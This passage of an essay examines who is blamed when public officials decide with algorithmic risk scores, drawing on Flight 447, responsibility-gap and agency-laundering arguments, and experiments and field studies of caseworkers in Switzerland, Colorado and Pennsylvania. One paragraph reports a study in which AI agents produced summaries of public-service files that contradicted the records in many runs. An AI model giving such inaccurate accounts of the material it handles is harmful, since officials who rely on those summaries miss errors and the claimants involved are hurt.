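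Elish doesn't deny that the crew could have saved the plane. But Airbus already knew that the tubes on this model could ice up and had begun to replace them, though not yet on this aircraft. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated Airbuses and had little practice flying by hand. The official French investigation named training and the design of the system's feedback among the causes, while American news reports led with the pilots' confusion.

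This goes beyond scapegoating because nobody has to plan it. Under the American certification standard that Elish describes, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. By that standard the autopilot on Flight 447 did not fail, which leaves the pilot as the only part of the system that could have failed. A contract for a decision tool can have the same effect. If it states that the tool "recommends" and the officer "decides", every wrong refusal is by definition the officer's error, and the supplier has still met the contract.

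The manufacturer, the airline, the regulators and three pilots shared control over Flight 447, but early headlines concentrated blame on the pilots. A French court acquitted Airbus and Air France in 2023. According to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026), the court found some "imprudence" but no indisputable causal link to the accident. On Thompson's criteria, this finding is fault without causation. In May 2026 an appeals court convicted both companies of manslaughter and fined each the maximum of 225,000 euros. DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026) reports that the court held them "solely and entirely responsible". Both companies said they would appeal.

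The verdict shows that blame can shift away from the operator in a moral crumple zone when a forum has years to examine the evidence. It doesn't refute Elish, who was writing about public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, and not about legal liability. As a moral judgement, though, "solely and entirely" would be about as one-sided as the headlines, since the pilot who raised the nose was also a cause.

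Elish's counterexample helps predict when operators will take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the blame went to the software and its manufacturer. The harm came to light only after months of inquiry, and the technicians had almost no way to know anything was wrong. Wrongful benefit refusals also tend to emerge slowly, which should protect Dray from blame. The payslip in the file should count against him, because an observer can point to what he missed. Elish's theory doesn't establish which factor matters more, so finding out requires experiments that measure whom people blame.

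### Whether learning software leaves nobody responsible

Elish worries that the wrong person will take the blame, but the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that sometimes nobody may be responsible. In his view, people are responsible for what they can control and foresee. The rules of a learning machine, he wrote, "are not fixed during the production process", because the machine can change them while it operates, so neither its maker nor its owner can foresee what it will do. If it causes harm, nobody had enough control to be responsible, which leaves a responsibility gap. His examples include a children's toy that injures a child while learning its way around a new home.

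Matthias's argument is strongest for a tool that keeps learning while in use, so it covers fewer public decisions than people sometimes suppose. An engineer chose the three-month average in Pell's case, and it will stay at three months until someone changes it. Even a model that has learned its rules from past cases may stay fixed once the agency installs it, so staff can test it before using it on claims.

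Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, deny that AI has to create a responsibility gap in a public agency. They use the term "ethics sink" for an arrangement in which responsibility is lost, and argue that these sinks result from how the technology and the institution around it are designed. An agency can choose whether a system keeps records, whether staff can check that it is working, and which human answers for it, so if it buys an unpredictable tool and keeps no records, it has created the gap itself.

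This reply is convincing because it focuses on the decision to sell the toy rather than on the accident. Somebody chose to sell a heavy, unpredictable, moving object for use around small children, and that choice was under human control even if nobody could have foreseen that the toy would knock over this child on this day. Similarly, an agency that installs a tool whose behavior it can't predict has made a foreseeable kind of mistake possible.

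Schmitz and Bryson's argument doesn't remove every difficulty. Suppose an agency tests a tool thoroughly and keeps good records, but still refuses an eligible claimant because of a combination of facts that no reasonable person would have thought to test. Nobody may be to blame. But the same thing can happen with a paper form, and strict liability would still compensate the claimant. The harder case for Schmitz and Bryson is an agency whose design is plainly negligent although no individual in it was. Their argument shows that the institution is at fault, but it doesn't answer Thompson's question of which people in it to blame.

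### Hiding a choice behind a tool

An organisation that says nobody could have controlled its software may also be making an excuse. In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) describe a wrong they compare to money laundering, in which a person hides the source of illegal cash by mixing it with honest takings. In their main example, the head of a university department wants to abolish a subject. She has the authority to do this herself, but to avoid its teachers' anger, she appoints a committee whose members she knows will agree with her. When the teachers complain, she tells them the committee decided.

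Their definition of laundering has five conditions. Someone is morally responsible for a matter, and gives another person, a process or a tool a causal role in it. They present that substitute as having good qualities, such as neutrality or reliability. This obscures their own role, and as a result they fail to account for something they should account for. The last condition separates laundering from ordinary delegation. If the head of department had appointed the same committee because she believed in democratic decisions, it would not have been laundering, even if she could have predicted the vote. She would owe her colleagues an explanation of why she set up the committee, and she could give a true one.

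Rubel and colleagues apply the definition to Houston's schools, which used a statistical model called EVAAS in deciding which teachers to dismiss. The district defended the model as a reliable measure of pupils' progress, but measuring progress is different from measuring how much a teacher contributed to it. The American Statistical Association pointed out in 2014 that most studies find teachers have only a marginal effect on test scores. The district told dismissed teachers that they were ineffective, which the model could not establish. This denied them the chance to contest the real reason for their dismissal, the district's decision to judge them by their EVAAS scores.

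Agency laundering is a serious charge, and Rubel and colleagues leave open whether people can do it by accident. If they can, the term covers both managers who set out to deceive and managers who misunderstood their own statistics. Both groups leave the teacher without a proper account, but the first is far more culpable.

Suppose Pell's agency set the tool to recommend refusal at a score of 70 to meet the minister's savings target, then told claimants that an objective system had assessed them. The agency would have disguised its own choice as the tool's objective assessment. If it had published the real reason for the figure, the policy might have been just as bad, but Pell would have known whom to argue with.

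Rubel and colleagues point out that an agency can use a person, as well as a tool, to deflect responsibility. The agency can truthfully tell a journalist that an officer signs every refusal, while Dray tells Pell that the computer scored her at 83, and neither mentions the people who chose the number 70.

### The case for naming one person

These evasions are the best reason to want one named person behind each decision. In *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, the philosopher Trystan Goetze imagines a student applying for a loan. If a human adviser forgets to mention an offer for students, the student can bring it up, ask for the adviser's reasons, challenge them, and complain to a supervisor. If software has no question about whether she is a student, she has no way to raise the point. This would matter even if the software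 were more accurate than the adviser, because it would still make errors and somebody would have to hear about them.

Pell needs the same thing. She could get the refusal corrected by explaining in one sentence how schools pay their cooks, provided that someone has a duty to listen. That person's telephone number would be much more useful to her than a list of nine people who each contributed to the refusal.

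The other argument concerns incentives. Schmitz and Bryson point out that accountability works only on those who respond to reward and penalty, and software doesn't respond to either. Dividing a penalty among many people can weaken its effect on all of them. Suppose an official considers the effort of checking a file as bad as a penalty of 30, and skipping the check brings a one in ten chance of an error with a penalty of 500. The expected penalty for skipping is 50, so she checks. If five people who could each have caught the error split the penalty equally, each faces an expected penalty of 10, and nobody has a selfish reason to check.

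But this is an argument against splitting the penalty, and it doesn't require a single culprit. If all five faced the full 500, each would have a reason to check unless she could rely on the others. The argument also doesn't favour penalising the person who signs. A penalty can improve a decision only if the person penalised can change something that affects it, and Dray can't change the three-month window. If the agency punished him only for wrongful grants, he would protect himself by refusing more people, as American welfare staff had reason to do under the Nixon audit. It is usually better to penalise a senior manager who can suspend the tool or order a new test.

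Schmitz and Bryson also describe a bargain in which officials accept limits on their own judgement and, in return, carry little or no blame for decisions that follow the rules. If an agency presses Dray to follow the tool and then blames him for following it, the agency has broken that bargain. He will probably conclude that he should keep his own records and trust nobody.

### Explaining without deserving the blame

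A defender of named officials can reply, with Gardner, that having to explain the refusal is not a punishment. Goetze goes further, with the example of a parent whose child has broken something. Even if the parent did nothing wrong, we expect them to explain, apologise and try to repair the damage. Goetze holds that the people who build, deploy and maintain a decision system should likewise take responsibility for its errors, even when nobody can show that they were at fault.

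Some philosophers would not separate the duty to answer from blame so easily. Rubel and colleagues cite Angela Smith, for whom blaming someone is in effect demanding that they justify themselves. On that view, Pell has already begun to blame Dray when she asks why he refused her. But if Dray showed her that he had called the school and received a false answer, she would have good reason to withdraw the blame, though she would still have been right to ask. The duty to answer therefore comes before the verdict, and Dray can owe Pell an answer without being at fault, even if asking is a mild form of blame.

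The more serious problem is practical, because Dray can explain almost nothing. He can admit that he didn't read the payslips, but he can't tell Pell why the tool scored her as it did, which is what she most needs to know. If the agency makes him its spokesman without telling him about the average, Pell will have someone to be angry with but very little information.

The parent in Goetze's example also has authority over the child, whereas Dray neither chose the tool nor maintains it. The duty to explain and repair better suits a named officer who can ask the engineer how the score arose, reverse the refusal and get the window changed for other claimants. The officer might be blameless, having joined the agency a week earlier, but she could still tell Pell that the system had counted Pell's August pay in June, apologise, and send her the money.

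## Experiments on how officials use algorithmic advice and who is blamed for errors

Martin Dray signed a refusal that a payslip in the same file contradicted. How much blame he deserves depends partly on how hard it is to notice a wrong score. Researchers can test this by giving people bad advice and recording what they do with it. They can also describe an official's mistake to members of the public and ask who they think is to blame.

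### Noticing a wrong recommendation

For about four decades, engineers have studied automation bias, the tendency to follow a tool's output despite evidence that it is wrong. Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci (2024) write in *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* that the bias affects experts as much as novices, often even after rigorous training. But they examined 35 systematic reviews of AI in government and found surprisingly little about it.

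In three Dutch experiments published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested whether people are more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than from a human expert. In the first, 605 people received a prediction that a teacher would perform badly, along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some were told that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. Those who were told it came from an algorithm were no more likely to follow it.

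The second experiment, with 904 people, gave the same result. It also tested selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The source of the advice, an algorithm or an expert, made no significant difference.

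In the third experiment, 1,345 civil servants did the task. Like the citizens, they showed no automation bias, but they also showed none of the citizens' selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran this study shortly after a scandal over childcare benefits, in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, and they suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but no civil servants took the test before the scandal, so their training, or a good guess at what the researchers were looking for, could also explain why they differed from the citizens.

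The null result on automation bias comes from comparing deference to a tool with deference to a human expert, so it doesn't rule out that people defer too much to both. If Dray would have signed the refusal just as quickly on a colleague's advice, he isn't biased toward software in particular, but Joan Pell still doesn't get her money.

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, in *Just like I thought* (2023), asked whether officials follow advice that conflicts with their professional judgement. They showed Dutch police officers recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. Only some recommendations agreed with what an officer's training and experience would suggest. They report that officers trusted and followed the advice that matched their own view, and that explaining the advice did not affect their trust in it.

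An officer who behaves like this will catch the tool's mistake when his own view is right, but will reject good advice when he is wrong. He can do either only if he has formed a view before seeing the score. Dray had read only a summary page when he saw the number 83, so he had no judgement for the score to contradict. An agency could hide the score until the officer has entered a provisional decision, although with ten minutes for each file that decision might be little better than a guess.

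Laboratory studies of criminal justice tools have also found that people don't simply copy the advice. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and AI, describes a 2019 experiment by Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which participants changed their predictions in only 7 per cent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another 2019 experiment, by Green and Chen, people who received advice predicted more accurately than people who didn't, but significantly less accurately than the algorithm.

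Banning overrides can harm some claimants even when a tool is better than officials on average, because the tool can still be wrong about the same people every time. Managers may be tempted to impose a ban after seeing results like this, and Zerilli and colleagues recommend barring people from interfering with a system that performs much better than they do. But Pell's tool might make fewer mistakes than Dray across all claims and still be wrong about almost every school cook who applies in July. A ban would stop Dray, the only person who could have helped those cooks, from correcting the decisions.

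### A trial with working caseworkers

Arni and Körtner (2026), in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, studied 86 caseworkers doing their ordinary jobs at public employment offices in the Swiss canton of Fribourg. Between October 2013 and February 2014, the caseworkers dealt with 3,183 newly registered job seekers. The canton wanted them to identify people at risk of long unemployment and help them early. Early in each case, the caseworker estimated how long the person would be out of work. Software also estimated this, and caseworkers saw its estimate for a randomly chosen half of the job seekers.

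The software predicted the length of unemployment poorly. When it predicted that one person would be unemployed for 100 days longer than another, the actual difference averaged only 4 days, compared with 33 days for the same gap in the caseworkers' own estimates. The caseworkers were therefore given predictions that were worse than their own, and they had no way of knowing how precise those predictions were.

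The caseworkers don't seem to have believed the software's prediction much. About three months later, they gave a new estimate for 1,174 of the job seekers. Those who had seen the prediction had revised their views only slightly more than those who had not. By then the caseworkers had learned a good deal from the job seekers, so an early effect on their beliefs could have faded.

Arni and Körtner describe what should have happened if the plan had worked. A caseworker combines her own estimate of how long someone will be unemployed, *b*, with the software's prediction, *p*. If she gives her own estimate the weight λ, her new estimate is λ*b* + (1 − λ)*p*. She then puts in effort in proportion to the new estimate, because a longer spell of unemployment has more days that she could prevent. Suppose she expected 140 days, the software predicted 60, and she gave her own estimate three times as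 much weight as the software's. Her new estimate would be 0.75 × 140 + 0.25 × 60 = 120 days, and her effort should fall by a seventh.

In Fribourg the opposite happened. Caseworkers who saw a short prediction became more likely to call the job seeker back for a second meeting within a month. These job seekers left unemployment sooner, and their later wages were no different. People with long predictions, whom the canton had wanted to help, got no comparable increase in attention.

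The paper attributes this to fear of blame. A caseworker whose client is out of work for 140 days can normally tell her supervisor that the case was difficult. If the software predicted 60 days, the supervisor may conclude that she did too little, but if it predicted 200, the same 140 days look like a success. She therefore has the most reason to put effort into clients for whom the prediction sets a demanding but achievable target. This fits the paper's finding that the effect was largest where the caseworker also expected a short spell of unemployment.

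Caseworkers are unlikely to have done this simply because they always favour easy cases to make their results look good. Among job seekers whose predictions nobody saw, Arni and Körtner found that caseworkers did not hold more early meetings with people they expected to find work quickly.

The trial randomised which predictions caseworkers saw, so it is good evidence that the predictions changed their behaviour. But only one of the four kinds of behaviour that Arni and Körtner measured clearly changed. Sanctions, places on training and work programmes, and the number of job applications required stayed much the same. The evidence about motive is weaker, because Arni and Körtner modelled caseworkers as avoiding blame but did not measure whether this was their motive. Caseworkers may instead have made an extra effort for people whose favourable predictions suggested they were close to getting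 a job. Showing the predictions to supervisors in some offices and hiding them in others would help to distinguish these explanations.

### Whom observers blame

The legal scholar Harry Surden described in 2021 how a risk score might put pressure on a judge. If she releases a defendant despite a high score and he commits another crime, critics can blame her for ignoring the score. If she follows the score, she can cite it to defend her decision. On this view, overriding a tool that was right should bring more blame than following a tool that was wrong.

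Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (2024), tested how advice affects blame, using samples of the American public. In their story, a judge gives probation to a repeat drunk driver, who drives drunk again and causes a crash that kills a pedestrian. In some versions the judge decides alone. In others she follows or rejects advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both. Respondents rated how much they blamed the judge on a scale of 1 to 10.

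The first study used two samples, of 923 and 1,842 people. Respondents blamed a judge who followed the algorithm's bad advice slightly more than one who decided alone, by 9 per cent of the scale, or about 0.8 of a point. They blamed a judge who overrode the algorithm's correct advice to imprison the driver more by about 6 per cent of the scale, or roughly half a point. The two increases did not differ significantly, and advice from a probation officer had much the same effect.

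Respondents also blamed the algorithm when it had recommended release, but they did not blame the judge any less. Like Thompson, people evidently don't treat blame as a fixed amount to divide among everyone involved.

When the researchers repeated the study with 1,423 new respondents, they found no significant difference in blame between a judge who used the algorithm and one who did not. However, respondents who trusted experts most blamed a judge who overrode the algorithm about 33 per cent more than did those who trusted experts least.

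Some respondents thought that a judge who agreed with the algorithm had given up her duty to think for herself. Ozer and colleagues calculate that this view accounts for about 66 per cent of the extra blame for following the advice. But the extra blame was tiny, and the part they attribute to this view is 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1.

In *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022), a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Initiative on the Digital Economy, participants read about decisions in courts, hiring, admissions and healthcare that appeared racially biased. They held the human decision-maker less responsible when an AI system had contributed, although they expected algorithms to be less accurate in these fields. A human adviser reduced the responsibility participants assigned to the decision-maker by a similar amount.

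In both studies, observers treat an algorithm much like a human adviser. The results differ on whether having an adviser helps the decision-maker, perhaps because the studies involve different kinds of error. When a decision looks racist, observers wonder whether the person who made it is prejudiced, and an adviser's involvement provides another explanation. Nobody suspects the judge in the drunk-driving story of a bad motive, so the advice gives observers no reason to think better of her.

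Research on companies supports this reading. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Outrage than Human Discrimination* argues that people see less prejudice behind a discriminatory decision when an algorithm makes it, and so feel less outrage. They are also less likely to find the company legally liable.

Public bodies may not get the same benefit. In *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,483 people in the Netherlands and found that respondents held public organisations just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as for discrimination by a human. Both results can hold, because people can be less angry with an organisation and still hold it just as responsible. The Dutch may also judge a public agency more strictly than other people judge a firm, and the memory of the childcare benefits scandal may have made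 them stricter still.

The Dutch respondents assigned more responsibility to a public body that had developed its algorithm in-house than to one that had used an outside developer. If people judge other errors in the same way, they would blame Pell's agency less for buying its tool than for building an identical one, even though the agency's own purchasing team set the tool to recommend refusal at a score of 70.

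Observers also blame designers if researchers ask about them. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) found that considering unfairness and harm led people to blame the designers and users of AI systems more. Explainability did not affect how much they blamed the system, its developers or its users. Adding an explanation to Dray's screen may help him spot an error, but it probably won't change whom the public blames.

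Ozer and colleagues' results don't settle whether a moral crumple zone exists, because the judge in their story, unlike Elish's operators, had full control over the decision. Researchers could test this directly by comparing an official who could override the tool with one who could only sign, and checking whether observers noticed the difference.

The story also covers only one kind of mistake, releasing someone who goes on to do harm. Ozer and colleagues could not test unnecessary imprisonment, since nobody can know what the prisoner would have done if free. Pell's case is closer to unnecessary imprisonment, because her refusal hurts someone who was entitled to help and produces no accident for a newspaper to report.

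### Whether officials follow a tool to protect themselves

In the American surveys, agreeing with the algorithm did not protect the judge from blame or affect whether respondents would vote for her. If officials follow tools to protect themselves, they must at least believe that doing so is safer, and these results give them little reason to expect a better reaction from the public.

But most officials don't stand for election, and they may be more afraid of a supervisor, an auditor or a lawyer. Ozer and colleagues mention a school therapist who told *The New Yorker* that he would be unlikely to go against an AI evaluation that a student might be suicidal, because of potential liability. His employer's lawyers might react very differently from a sample of the public.

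Officials can also have a reason to follow a tool even when observers blame both kinds of error equally, because some errors are much easier to find. Suppose that Pell's agency discovers one in five wrongful grants, through audits, but only one in fifty wrongful refusals, because few claimants appeal. If Dray thinks a claimant is eligible with probability *q*, his chance of blame is 0.20 × (1 − *q*) if he grants the claim and 0.02 × *q* if he refuses it. An officer who cared only about avoiding blame would refuse unless he was more than 91 per cent sure that the claimant qualified. He would do this without any software, but a tool that recommends refusal gives him a respectable reason to cite.

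Evidence from real decisions is suggestive. Ozer and colleagues summarise a study by the economist Alex Albright of bail decisions in Kentucky, where a lenient recommendation made a lenient decision about 50 per cent more likely in marginal cases. Albright argues that this is because judges expect part of the blame to fall on the recommendation if the decision goes wrong. But they might also have read it as official guidance on how lenient to be and followed it because they thought the state wanted them to.

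Arni and Körtner point out that the Kentucky tool and the Fribourg tool create different incentives. A tool that recommends an action can protect the official who takes it, while one that predicts an outcome gives her supervisor a standard to judge her by and can deprive her of an excuse. Dray's screen does some of both, since it shows the word "refuse" next to a score for how likely the claim is to fail. If he refuses, he has followed the recommendation. If he grants the claim and it proves invalid, his manager can see that he granted it despite a high score.

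Fear of blame may even make officials more careful. Zerilli and colleagues report that accountability mechanisms seem to counteract some effects of automation bias, because people are less likely to take a tool's output at face value when they have something to lose. The effect probably depends largely on what officials expect to have to explain. Dray would have a reason to read the payslips if his manager regularly asked whether the claimants he refused had been eligible, not only why he had overridden the tool.

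None of these experiments shows that fear of blame makes officials follow a wrong recommendation. The American surveys are evidence against the idea that following a recommendation protects officials from public blame, and the Fribourg caseworkers, if they were avoiding blame at all, did it by working harder. Self-protection is still a reasonable guess about why officials follow recommendations in some offices, particularly those that check one kind of error much more than the other. But Dray may have followed the score simply because he was short of time, so it isn't safe to assume he was protecting himself.

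### What short scenarios leave out

A survey scenario usually puts everything the reader needs on one page, and researchers want respondents who will read it. Ozer and colleagues dropped respondents who failed attention checks, which left 62 per cent of their first online sample and about 40 per cent of the later one. This makes sense if the aim is to learn what people think of the story, but many people who judge a real scandal have read only a headline, which may omit that the official had an adviser.

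Workload is the bigger problem for experiments on noticing errors. A participant who has a single file with a clear contradiction in it has every reason to look closely, but Dray has 45 files a day. In the engineer's tests, the tool's results differed from past decisions in 6 cases out of 100, so even if every difference was a mistake by the tool, he would see fewer than three mistakes a day. To find them, he would have to spend four minutes reading the payslips in each file, or three hours a day. A person who spots the error in an experiment might well stop looking for errors after a month in Dray's job.

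Habit may make this worse. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), the social psychologist Nicolas Spatola describes his own research on tools that give people direct answers. People came to rely on these tools more over time, and when a tool later gave wrong guidance, this reliance made them worse at detecting even obvious errors. An experiment that ends after one decision cannot measure this change.

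Experimental scenarios also tend to supply a reliable record that contradicts the tool, but an official who reads only a summary written by software may never see the contradiction. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) tested AI agents, programs that choose their own next steps, on invented public-service files. When told to summarise the files in a folder, the agents read the main records in half of the runs. When given a looser instruction to see what needed doing, the most active model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced a document that contradicted the records in 35 per cent of its runs. Newer models may do better, but a careful official who checked a score against such a document could still miss the error in the score.

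Even a trial with real officials can miss the effects of long exposure. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) classifies trials by whether they took place in real use or in a "contrived and stylized setting", and by how they assigned people or tasks to the tool. In Fribourg, each caseworker saw predictions for some job seekers and not for others. If months of using the software had made a caseworker less attentive in general, both groups would have been affected, and comparing them would not have revealed the change. Researchers could detect it by giving the tool to some offices and not to others, and following the same officials for a year or more.

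## Field studies of workers who decide with a risk score

Douglas County, Colorado, let researchers record its child welfare workers while they decided real cases. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses verbatim transcripts of 41 meetings, which covered 207 reports of suspected abuse or neglect. At each meeting, a team of caseworkers read the reports and recommended either an investigation or no further action.

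A decision tool gave each child a score from 1 to 20, based on the risk that the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. A score below 9 meant a risk of less than 5 per cent, and a score of 20 meant a risk of 35 per cent. The county chose at random which teams could see the score, and told them to discuss the report before they looked. The teams spent about 12 minutes on an average report, barely more than Martin Dray has for a claim. But several people shared the work, and they had formed a view before they saw a score that might contradict it.

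### How caseworkers read the scores

Caseworkers paid most attention to very high and very low scores. If such a score agreed with their decision, they said so and moved on. Eiermann and colleagues never saw a team question a score that supported its decision. Scores in the middle frustrated caseworkers. When one undecided team looked up the score and found an 8, someone responded, "It's like, eh?" Another caseworker called 12 a "very neutral number". The screen also showed the percentage risk behind each score, which was less than 5 per cent for an 8, but caseworkers discussed only the scores. They had to decide yes or no on an investigation, and the tool came with no rule about how much risk justified one.

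When a score contradicted the team's judgment, caseworkers usually explained it away. They argued that the tool relied too heavily on a family's history, gave too much weight to risk factors such as alcohol, or lacked context. One team recommended no action on a report with a score of 19 because the old concerns were "from the past" and the agency had already investigated them.

Some of these arguments were sound. The tool used nothing from the current report, so its score could not reflect an injury a teacher had just described. But caseworkers often misunderstood what the tool did use. One explained a low score by pointing out that the family's only history was a drink-driving charge, although the tool did not use parents' criminal records.

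Eiermann and colleagues found only two instances in which a high score changed the decision. In one, a score of 16 led a team to reconsider a report of physical abuse, because nobody could rule out abuse as the cause of a child's cuts. In the other, a team had decided against a new investigation of alleged sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. After seeing a score of 20, they alerted the colleagues handling that case and proposed to combine the two.

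The researchers also tested whether scores predicted decisions across the referrals and found no significant association. The estimate is imprecise, as a ten-point rise in the score could plausibly be associated with anything from a fall of about 60 per cent in the odds of an investigation to a rise of about 80 per cent. Even a strong association would not have shown that the score influenced anyone, since careful caseworkers' judgments would often match a good tool's scores anyway. The transcripts are better evidence of influence because they record what a team thought before it saw the score and what it did afterwards.

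Eiermann and colleagues found no principled resistance to the tool. Caseworkers did not delay using it, discourage colleagues from using it or treat it as a threat to their profession. They opened the score when they were supposed to and sometimes made a game of guessing it. They objected to particular scores, not to scoring families. The tool's newness may partly explain this, and the paper suggests that caseworkers may also have been less inclined to resist than judges because they spend less time in their jobs and have less power. They also knew about the cameras, which might have discouraged open opposition. But a team that disregards a score of 19 without protest has as much control over the decision as one that protests against the tool.

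The transcripts don't show whether the teams were right. One team decided not to investigate a neglect report with a risk score of 19 after a caseworker remarked that the boy had soap to wash with and had "eventually made it home from school", but the conversation doesn't show whether he was safe.

### A fault that produced wrong scores

To judge overrides, researchers need to know when the tool was wrong. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, they could identify such cases because of a software fault. In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scored families from 1 to 20, for staff who answer its child abuse hotline. For some calls, database queries wrongly returned zeros for parts of a family's record, so staff saw an incorrect score.

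De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores staff had seen and the decisions they had made. Their data covered 11,802 referrals from before and after the tool's introduction. Staff investigated about 45 per cent of referrals in both periods, probably because the county lacked the resources for more, but the tool changed which families they chose. They investigated 71 per cent of the referrals with the highest recalculated risk, up from 58 per cent before the tool.

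If the score for a child's risk of removal was 18 or more, the tool labelled an investigation mandatory, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the referral. Staff nevertheless investigated only 66 per cent of the referrals with this label. They were better than chance at spotting false alarms, but they still investigated 57 per cent of the referrals that had the label only because of the fault.

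Staff did better when the fault made a score too low. Among referrals with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and around 30 per cent of the rest. When social workers then visited the families, they opened a case for more than half of the first group and 15 per cent of the second. This suggests that staff had noticed a real problem in the first group.

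They could do this because they had heard the caller and could open the records that the tool had misread. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that the staff had learned to do the job without a score. Dray had similar evidence in Joan Pell's payslips, but much less opportunity to use it.

In this study, an error is a difference between the displayed score and the score the tool would have produced from correct data. The recalculated score could still be a poor guide to a child's safety. The records may also have changed between the call and the recalculation, for example if staff identified a different person as the abuser. Some of the agreement between staff and the recalculated scores may therefore reflect later information, though De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes mattered less than the fault.

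### Racial disparities with and without the tool

In a 2022 study, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues compared the decisions of Allegheny staff with those the tool would have made alone. The county then sent the researchers better data, and they repeated the analysis. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) report the corrected figures in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. The last row below is calculated from their count of children whose scores made an investigation mandatory.

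| Who is investigated | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Staff decisions before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff decisions with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Every child the tool rated high-risk | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Only children with a mandatory score | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 points |

Staff produced a smaller gap than the tool would have produced alone, so their discretion kept the tool from widening the disparity. But the gap was almost the same as before the tool was in use, so staff did little to reduce the disparity that already existed. The size of the tool's gap depends on the cut-off, as the last two rows show, and the county never proposed to let the tool decide by itself.

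A smaller gap does not show that the decisions were more accurate. In the original analysis, the tool alone was right about 51.0 per cent of children and staff were right about 46.5 per cent. With the corrected data, the tool's figure fell to 48.4 per cent and the staff's rose to 50.4 per cent. Stapleton and colleagues conclude that these data cannot show which was more accurate. An investigation can itself affect whether the county later removes a child, which makes a prediction of removal hard to check. Staff also cared mostly about immediate danger, while the tool predicted events over two years.

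### Pressure to agree

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) visited the Allegheny hotline after staff had used the tool for about five years. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, they spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners, who recommend a decision, and four supervisors, who make it.

The staff described the kind of knowledge that could explain De-Arteaga and colleagues' results. In one case, the score was apparently high because the records included a father who the screener knew was in jail and had no contact with his child. In other cases, separated parents had repeatedly reported each other during a dispute, and each report could raise the score.

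But the workers did not always act on what they knew. An internal analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode the tool's mandatory investigations. The workers didn't know whether the team had set an acceptable rate, but they believed they had exceeded one in some months. Some said they occasionally agreed with the tool against their own judgement. One supervisor explained, "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool".

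Supervisors also had to write a reason for each of these overrides. The tool's designers wanted this to make staff reflect, but the workers found it tedious and thought their reasons rarely led to any change. They sometimes received replies explaining why the score had been correct, and some stopped sending comments. They believed they disagreed with the tool less often than before.

The county had told staff little about how the tool worked because it feared that they would manipulate the data to get the score they wanted. Some workers experimented instead, running the tool with and without a particular relative to see how the score changed. One worker, who believed that the type of allegation affected the score, was reluctant to enter allegations that might raise it unfairly. These workers were using discretion over what went into the tool, which a record of overrides would not show.

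Kawakami and colleagues observed only 21 recommendations and decisions made with the tool, so they cannot show how many outcomes the pressure changed. But their findings raise doubt about how long the skill that De-Arteaga and colleagues found will last. De-Arteaga and colleagues' data ended in 2017, when the tool was new, whereas four of the nine screeners Kawakami and colleagues interviewed had never done the job without it.

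### The Allegheny tool since these studies

According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019), the county replaced the first version of the tool in December 2018. The fault and the racial disparity figures therefore concern a version the county no longer uses. The second version stopped using welfare records and took account of broad types of allegation.

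*Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (2023), which studied the later version of the tool, found that staff investigated a larger share of the less serious reports that the tool classified as high-risk. But among the children investigated after such reports, the share for whom the county opened a case fell by 8 percentage points. Changes in policy may explain part of this drop, because the share also fell for more serious reports, which the law requires staff to investigate.

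By 2024 the tool could also recommend no investigation. The department's *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) describes this as the default when the score is 12 or lower and every child is at least seven years old. Supervisors may override either default and, according to the department, do so regularly. The county's public page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, still presents the tool as in use and describes the score as an estimate of the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years.

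The tool also features in a lawsuit that a federal judge has refused to dismiss. A disabled couple allege that the county took their child because of their disabilities. The campaign group NCCPR (2026) reports that only people are defendants, but the family's lawyers say a caseworker told the couple, "The machine has labeled you as high-risk." The tool advises on whether to investigate a family, not on whether to remove a child, and when Kawakami and colleagues visited, the caseworkers who dealt with families did not see its score. If the caseworker did say this, they were denying their own discretion in the way Lipsky described, and blaming the tool for a decision it was not designed to make.

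### Overrides as a limited budget

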